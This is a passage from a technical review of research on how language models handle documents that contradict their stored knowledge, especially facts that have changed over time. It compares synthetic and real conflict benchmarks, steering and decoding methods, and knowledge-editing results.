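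To compare how models used the evidence, the team measured how far it moved their probabilities for "True", "False" and "None" in the right direction. A rise counts as a fraction of the largest possible rise, and a fall as a fraction of the largest possible fall. Suppose evidence refutes a claim, and a model's probabilities change like this:

| Verdict | Without evidence | With evidence | Change as a fraction of the possible change |
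|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 |
| True | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 |

All three changes are in the right direction, so the score is their average, 0.5. A score of 1 means the model followed the evidence completely, and a negative score means it moved away from the evidence.

On the synthetic datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and refuting evidence often had a negative score. On DRUID, negative scores were rare, but the models followed supporting evidence less than on the synthetic sets. Compared with real text, the synthetic datasets therefore exaggerated both how much the models followed evidence and how much they went against it. Some of the difference may arise because language models wrote some of the synthetic text. Llama 2 7B generated ConflictQA's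 claims and ChatGPT generated some of its supporting evidence, and other research has found that models make more use of text that agrees with their memory.

No single feature of the evidence explained much of the variation within DRUID. Llama was less likely to follow long refuting evidence, and both models were more likely to follow refuting evidence from fact-checking sites. Hagström and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers write more assertively and address the claim directly, a combination of features that would be missed by measuring each one separately.

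### Documents about facts that have changed

DRUID shows how messy real evidence can be, but its claims are not mainly about changes over time. Some evidence suggests that changed facts are harder to correct even when researchers construct the documents. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, summarises results from DYNAMICQA, the dataset of static, changing and disputed facts. The researchers gave models contradictory passages and measured how much the models' answer probabilities shifted. Passages about static facts had more effect than passages about facts that change often. How often a fact changes predicted resistance to correction more consistently than how popular its subject is.

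This is the reverse of what a user would want, since a model should be slowest to revise facts that never change. One possible explanation is that when the answer to a question changes over time, the model has already read several answers, and another document adds just one more. The measure tracks shifts in probability, so it doesn't directly show how often a model would give an outdated answer.

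As Phan and Nguyen describe it, the WikiRecentChanges benchmark also compares about 2,400 facts that changed in 2025 with 2,381 that stayed the same. The language model Qwen-3-14B wrote the passages, so differences in the style of real documents are less likely to distort the comparison. Telling the models the current date and their own knowledge cutoff mostly brought small gains.

Real documents pose another problem because the collection may contain both the old answer and the new one. Liu and Roth cite a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. HoH was designed to measure the harm from outdated documents, using 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents. Ouyang and colleagues found that models became highly prone to giving confident wrong answers when they encountered outdated information, even though they could reply that they were unsure.

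An outdated document can agree with the model if the model's knowledge is equally old, in which case only the newer document contradicts it. This resembles Xie and colleagues' mixed evidence, except that both documents were true when written, so a reader has to work out which is more recent.

### Old and new passages about Vietnam's provinces

Phan and Nguyen tested this situation with the Vietnamese reform of July 2025. For each province and district with a Wikipedia article, they took the last version from before 12 June 2025 that didn't describe the reform, and a version from after 15 July. Most wards have no article, so for these they generated short passages from the official tables and dated them 1 June or 1 October 2025. Of the 2,281 passages, 1,002 came from Wikipedia and 1,279 from templates.

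Seven of the models, all small (1.7 to 4 billion parameters), hadn't learned of the reform. Without passages, they gave outdated answers to about half the questions in the full benchmark. Five other models had learned of it: Muse-Glimmer-30B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the range of outdated answers within each group.

| Passages in the prompt | Seven models unaware of the reform | Five models that knew of it |
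|---|---|---|
| New passage only | 2–19% | 0–0.8% |
| Old and new passages from the same kind of source | 14–30% | 0–5% |
| Old template passage and new Wikipedia excerpt | 32–62% | 1–16% |

With only the new passage, the small models answered 71% to 98% of the questions correctly, so most of them could use the correction. Adding the old passage brought back many of the outdated answers. Stating the date of each passage reduced outdated answers by at most 4 percentage points. The small models evidently made little use of the dates, which should have been enough to show which passage was current.

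Knowing about the reform may have protected the other five models, because a model that has stored the new map has some support in memory for the new passage, instead of only for the old one. However, the five models also differ from the seven in size or in the company that made them, and a larger model may be better at comparing two documents. Training two copies of one model, only one of them on text about the reform, would separate the effect of knowledge from that of ability.

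The bottom row of the table suggests that the form of a passage matters as well as its date. A template states the old province directly, while a Wikipedia excerpt may mention the new one among other details. Some of the small models had trouble with the excerpts even when given only the new one, and gave outdated answers to 1% to 34% of these 220 questions. When given both passages, they may therefore have chosen the older one because it was clearer.

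For 79% of the questions in the benchmark, the new passage was a template. As Phan and Nguyen point out, templates are cleaner than real documents, so models would probably do worse on a typical collection of old and new web pages.

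## Do results on synthetic conflicts carry over to real changes over time?

Researchers have developed many methods for making a model follow a document that contradicts its memory, or ignore one that is wrong. They usually test them on swapped names or generated passages about facts that never changed. Whether the methods also help with outdated answers depends on how real changes differ from invented ones and whether those differences affect what models do.

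### Five differences between a swapped name and a real change

Suppose a model names Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister. A news report from August 2024 that names Keir Starmer creates a real conflict. To make a synthetic one, a researcher could take a 2023 article about Sunak's government and replace his name with that of Lewis Hamilton, a racing driver. The case for treating real changes as a separate problem rests on five features:

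| Feature of a real change | What the name swap has |
|---|---|
| The old answer was once true and appears in many documents | The same, though the answer usually hasn't expired |
| The new answer is true and plausible | A false and often absurd answer |
| The old and new documents were both accurate when written, and differ by date | One document that was never accurate |
| The event changes other facts too | One changed name |
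| The model may already have stored something about the change | An answer that the model can't have learned |

Name swaps contradict well-attested answers, because researchers usually choose questions that the model gets right. This affects how models respond to a conflicting passage. GPT-4 kept its remembered answers more often for popular subjects, and *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) that models are less receptive to a passage when their memory of the fact is stronger. Because it contradicts a well-attested answer, a name swap is in this respect closer to a real change than the real passages used by Kortukov and colleagues, which mostly corrected answers that had never been true.

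Models also followed Xie and colleagues' coherent passages more readily than passages with swapped names, which suggests that plausibility matters. A model can't check a claim about events after its cutoff, so a true answer can influence it more than a false one only if the true answer is more plausible or matches something the model has already stored.

*PRISM Edit* (2026) includes two datasets that could test whether results on synthetic conflicts carry over to real changes. TimeConflict contains 22,708 changes from Wikidata that took effect from January 2023 onwards. A fictional version keeps the old answers and the dates but replaces each new answer with a random one from the same relation, so a politician's successor might become someone who held an unrelated office. Any difference in a model's behaviour between the two sets must therefore come from the new answers. However, the real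 answers are more plausible and also more likely to be in the training data. Using only models with training cutoffs before 2023 would remove the second difference.

The third feature, that both documents were accurate when written, changes what a model should do. It should accept an accurate newer document but reject a false one, even if both contradict its memory in the same way. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts its data by this distinction, classifying a conflict as temporal only if every piece of evidence was true at its own point in time, and as misinformation if some of it is incorrect.

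Datasets don't always meet that standard. *ConflictBank* (2024), which other researchers have used for training, creates "temporal" conflicts by swapping the answer for another of the same type and adding a future time span. The new answer is invented, so the document was never accurate. The dates are set in the future to avoid a clash with anything recent that the model has learned, which also rules out cases where the model already knows about the change.

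Partial knowledge of a change seems to matter. Many models that had stored the new map of Vietnam's provinces gave it only when the question included a date or named the reform. Tests with invented answers can't reproduce this situation, in which the model needs a reminder more than new information. Partial knowledge may also make a model more likely to accept what a document says, but this is less certain because the tests with old and new passages didn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of ability.

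### Do changeable facts respond differently to evidence?

If real changes are a distinct problem, models might treat evidence about changeable facts differently from evidence about fixed ones. Two studies from 2024 tested this and reached opposite conclusions. DYNAMICQA found that passages had less effect on models' answers about changeable facts, while Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, using their MULAN dataset, found that changeable facts were easier to update.

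The studies differed in almost everything else. DYNAMICQA has 5,689 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage in which the researchers replaced the answer. MULAN has 49,142 facts from Wikidata, and its prompts are bare statements of the form "Imagine that [altered fact]", followed by a sentence to complete. Strictly, following an instruction to imagine something is different from treating a document as true.

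They also measured different things. MULAN's update success is the share of cases in which the model gives exactly the replacement answer, counting only facts that it had answered correctly and confidently. DYNAMICQA's coherent persuasion score compares answers that the model generates with and without the passage. It puts answers with the same meaning into groups, R groups without the passage and U with it, and averages the difference between their probability distributions over all pairs:

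CP = (1/(R·U)) · Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ, pᵤ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A high score shows that the passage moved the model's answers, but not that the model adopted the answer in the passage.

Dey and colleagues reproduced both results, then applied each study's measures to the other's dataset. To do this, they had Llama 3.3 70B write Wikipedia-style passages for MULAN. The table shows the results for Llama 2 Chat, the only model they tested with every measure on both datasets.

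| Measure | DYNAMICQA, fixed | DYNAMICQA, changeable | MULAN, fixed | MULAN, changeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent persuasion score | 6.86 | 6.61 | 5.95 | 7.12 |
| Switched to the passage's answer | 72.5% | 57.7% | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| Update success | 44.3% | 26.6% | 38.7% | 52.4% |

For this model, changeable facts were harder to update than fixed ones on DYNAMICQA and easier on MULAN by all three measures, so the disagreement comes mainly from the datasets rather than the choice of measure. Mistral and Qwen2 showed the same reversal on the persuasion score. The base version of Llama 2 was an exception, with almost identical update success on DYNAMICQA's fixed and changeable facts.

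One likely cause is that DYNAMICQA identifies changeable facts by counting how often people edited the answer on Wikipedia, but an edit may only correct a mistake or add a synonym. Of its 2,495 changeable facts, 1,369 had an edit count of two, and the fixed facts had a count of one. The dataset also uses the same relations for both groups, including who directed a film, which can't change once the film is out.

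MULAN instead classifies facts by relation, treating a head of government as changeable and a birthplace as fixed. This is more accurate, but the two groups then contain different kinds of question. Some relations may be easier to update because their answers are shorter or because the model knows them less well. Without a passage, Llama 2 Chat answered 56% of MULAN's fixed questions correctly and 39% of its changeable ones. On DYNAMICQA the figures were only 23% and 18%, after Dey and colleagues corrected an error in the original scoring code. Many of the answers that DYNAMICQA's passages contradicted were therefore already wrong.

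MULAN's result also depends on the model. Changeable facts were easier to update than facts with a single fixed answer in only one of three sizes of Gemma 3, the 4-billion-parameter version, where the gap was 10 points. Dey and colleagues report the opposite pattern for the 1- and 12-billion versions, but those differences are less than one point, so it is safer to treat them as no difference.

These results weaken the earlier evidence from DYNAMICQA that models are hard to correct on facts that have changed. They don't show that such corrections are easy either, because the new answer in both datasets is an invented replacement. For example, a country's leader can change, but a passage naming a random leader doesn't describe a real change.

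### What transfer tests have tested

The most direct test would be to develop a method on synthetic conflicts and then measure its performance on facts that have really changed. Several 2026 studies test whether methods transfer to new datasets, but most of those datasets are also synthetic.

In October, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used steering, the technique that Hossain and colleagues had applied to outdated answers, to control whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. They compared a plain question, such as "What is the capital of France?", with the same question after the statement "The capital of France is Lyon." The direction is the difference between the average states at the last token:

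v = h̄(question alone) − h̄(false statement and question).

A positive multiple of v pushes the model towards its memory, and a negative one pushes it towards the prompt. The team computed v from NQ-Swap, a set of name swaps, and applied it unchanged to four other datasets. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that came from each source.

| Test set | From memory, before | From memory, after a push towards it | From the prompt, before | From the prompt, after a push towards it |
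|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| MemoTrap | 66.7 | 75.4 | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| CounterFact | 35.7 | 38.9 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

All four targets are synthetic. ParaConflict has passages on subjects such as Michael Jordan's career in football, MacNoise has altered search results, and MemoTrap asks for an unfamiliar ending to a familiar phrase. The direction worked on all four, but its effect ranged from less than one point to 68. If transfer varies this much between synthetic datasets, success on one is a poor predictor of success on real changes.

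Lou and colleagues also tested steering on two sets of retrieved documents. On RGB, where the passages support a false answer and the model scores by repeating it, steering raised the scores of four models by 5 to 20 points. On CRAG, which uses web pages that may be out of date or only partly relevant, the gains were 1.1 to 2.5 points. CRAG is their closest test to real use, but it doesn't score changed facts separately. A wrong answer may also come from poor reasoning or a missing page instead of a conflict. Following the prompt more closely could make answers worse when the page is older than the model's knowledge.

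Other methods change how a model chooses its next word. Contrastive decoding computes a score for each possible word with and without the document, and picks the word with the highest value of

(1 + a) · (score with the document) − a · (score without it).

Suppose "Sunak" scores 3 with the document and 4 without it, while "Starmer" scores 2 and 0. Ordinary decoding picks "Sunak". With contrastive decoding at a = 1, "Sunak" gets 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 and "Starmer" gets 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, so the model gives the newer name. But this can distort answers when there is no conflict to fix. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a small classifier to predict conflicts from the model's attention, and uses contrastive decoding only when the classifier predicts one.

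They then tested the classifier on datasets it hadn't trained on, using Llama 2 7B:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy if trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | Natural Questions | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| Natural Questions | NQ-Swap | 51.1% | 54.2% |
| NQ-Swap | ConflictKG | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| ConflictKG | NQ-Swap | 49.9% | 54.2% |

The losses are small, although the 76.9% on ConflictKG is slightly below the 77.5% of an older contrastive method that needs no training. Natural Questions has real passages, but Zhou and colleagues use it as a low-conflict test. They designed ConflictKG to simulate frequent updates to knowledge, but they made up the updates by replacing answers from Wikidata with similar ones and having a language model write the passages.

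### Training a model when to disbelieve a document

Methods that retrain the whole model raise a further problem, because the answer treated as correct in a synthetic conflict can be the opposite of the one a real update requires. In *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three specialist copies of a model: one to use reliable documents, one to weigh mixed evidence and one to reject false documents. They then trained a single model to imitate whichever specialist suited each example.

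After training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with false documents in the prompt rose from 11% to 48%. Its accuracy with correct documents rose too, so it hadn't simply learned to distrust documents. On ConflictQA, which the researchers had kept out of training, its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 42.7%. But the opposing passages in this test are false, so the model gets answers right by rejecting them. The test doesn't show what the model would do with a true report that contradicts a confident but outdated answer.

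*ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) included temporal conflicts in its training data. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training favours those that match the reference answer. Training on conflicts between documents together with conflicts between documents and the model's memory tended to make the model better at one kind and worse at the other. ReCon tracks how much each kind contributes to learning, and gives the model extra practice on the weaker one by restarting failed attempts from a point where the model suddenly became less certain.

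This raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-7B on ConflictBank from 76.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 82.8. On RAMDocs, which was not used in training and has more varied conflicting evidence, F1 rose from 53.3 to 58.7. Neither result includes a separate score for temporal conflicts.

Ma and colleagues grouped the temporal documents with misinformation as "conflicting" evidence, and counted only ConflictBank's original answer as correct. When a model already knew that answer, some training examples contained only conflicting documents, so training rewarded the model for ignoring a dated report of a change. Ignoring such reports makes sense within ConflictBank, where the changes are invented and set in the future, but it would be a mistake when the change is real.

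Other examples taught the model to accept a correction when its own answer was wrong, so the overall effect on real updates could be good or bad. The risk is greatest for facts like a long-serving leader's name, where the model may be as confident in an outdated answer as in a current one. None of these four studies measures this risk, because none reports a separate score for facts that really changed.

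### Facts that depend on other facts

When Starmer replaced Sunak as prime minister, the answers to many related questions also changed, such as where the prime minister's spouse was born. A model could learn the new name and still answer those questions from its old knowledge. Invented changes are a poor test of whether a model updates related answers, because their consequences are often undefined. For example, if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it is unclear whether Paris would have a different tower or none.

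*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to argue that counterfactual data miss the complexity of real changes. Its benchmark, TRACK, includes 500 questions based on Wikidata as of September 2025, which require a chain of four facts on average. The team asked a model about each fact ten times and counted the fact as known if the model's most common answer was correct. They then supplied the facts the model didn't know, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning, and asked the full question.

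A model can be right by luck, for example if the old and new leaders' spouses were born in the same city. The last column of the table therefore counts only correct answers whose reasoning included every required fact.

| Model | Correct, no facts supplied | Correct, fine-tuned on the facts | Correct, facts in the prompt | Correct with full reasoning, facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1% | 16.8% | 90.9% | 83.6% |
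| Qwen3 8B | 26.8% | 28.4% | 91.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6% | 35.2% | 34.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% | not tested | 93.7% | 70.8% |

Fine-tuning on the missing facts barely helped. The models may not have stored the facts, or may have stored them but been unable to use them in a chain of reasoning, and we can't tell which from these scores. Putting the facts in the prompt helped the Qwen and GPT models greatly but did almost nothing for Llama 3.2 11B. A Qwen model less than a sixth of Llama's size did very well, so real changes can't be inherently too hard to reason about, at least when the prompt contains only the relevant facts.

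Irrelevant facts made the task harder for some models. When the prompt contained the missing facts for all 500 questions, the score in the last column fell from 83.6% to 22.2% for Qwen3 1.7B but stayed at 70.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. TRACK also has programming tasks, where a model may remember a function that a library has since replaced. Supplying the correct usage raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate only from 48.0% to 49.2%, but the models already knew more of these facts, so they had less to gain.

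TRACK's facts are real, but not all of them have changed. A model may fail to give someone's birthplace because it never learned that fact. The benchmark counts this the same way as an outdated answer about who is prime minister, so its results can't show whether replacing outdated knowledge is harder than supplying missing knowledge.

### Invented and real edits

Knowledge editing, another way to update a model, makes a targeted change to the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, ideally without affecting anything unrelated. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) used the RippleEdits benchmark to study how such edits affect linked facts. According to Dey and colleagues, Cohen and Biran's team found that stating the correction in the prompt was often more reliable than editing the weights. TRACK's results for the Qwen models show a similar advantage for the prompt,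 though over fine-tuning rather than editing.

Research on editing has relied on invented data as heavily as research on conflicts has. CounterFact, for example, began as a test of editing. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* that earlier tests of editing methods used only small or synthetic datasets. They built WikiBigEdit, which has over 500,000 question-answer pairs from real changes to Wikidata, and used it to compare editing with retrieval and continued fine-tuning.

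WikiBigEdit differs from older tests in both scale and realism. An editing method that handles a thousand invented changes but fails on half a million real ones may be failing because there are so many. To find out whether realism matters, researchers would need to make equal numbers of real and invented edits to the same model, as the twin datasets in *PRISM Edit* would allow. Wikidata edits also don't always reflect changes in the world, because editors correct mistakes and fill gaps too. Dey and colleagues found the same weakness in DYNAMICQA's edit counts.

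### Replies in favour of synthetic data

The strongest reason for using synthetic conflicts is control. Lou and colleagues tested whether their direction was related to conflict by computing two more versions of it, one from statements that agreed with the model's answer and one from irrelevant text. On ParaConflict, the original direction raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9% to 86.5%, but the version based on irrelevant text also raised it to 74.0%, so most of the effect didn't depend on a contradiction. This test required matched statements that differed only in how they related to the model's answer, which would be hard to collect from real documents.

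Real changes also differ from one another in several ways at once. More people write about a head of state than about a football coach, so the old name is better established in the training data, but the new name also spreads faster. A change two years before a model's cutoff will have generated far more text than one in the month before it. If a model resists corrections about heads of state more than those about coaches, the cause could be the popularity of the subject, the date of the change or the type of post.

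Better synthetic data might also reproduce all five features of a real change. Hagström and colleagues doubt this, arguing that automatically generated text inevitably has properties that interfere with the results. But their evidence comes from two older datasets, neither of which was meant to imitate changes over time.

Such an attempt could build on the invented biographies that Pham and colleagues used for training. Another team could write 900 documents that place a person at one company and 100 later ones that place them at another, date them all, and update linked facts such as the city where the person works. Both employers would be plausible, each document would be accurate for its date, and a model trained on the documents would have learned something about the change before seeing a new document in the prompt. The team could then test the model on real changes with similar numbers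 of old and new mentions in its training text. If the model responded to both sets in the same way, researchers could use invented people to study outdated knowledge. If it didn't, real changes must have some important feature that is missing from the list of five.
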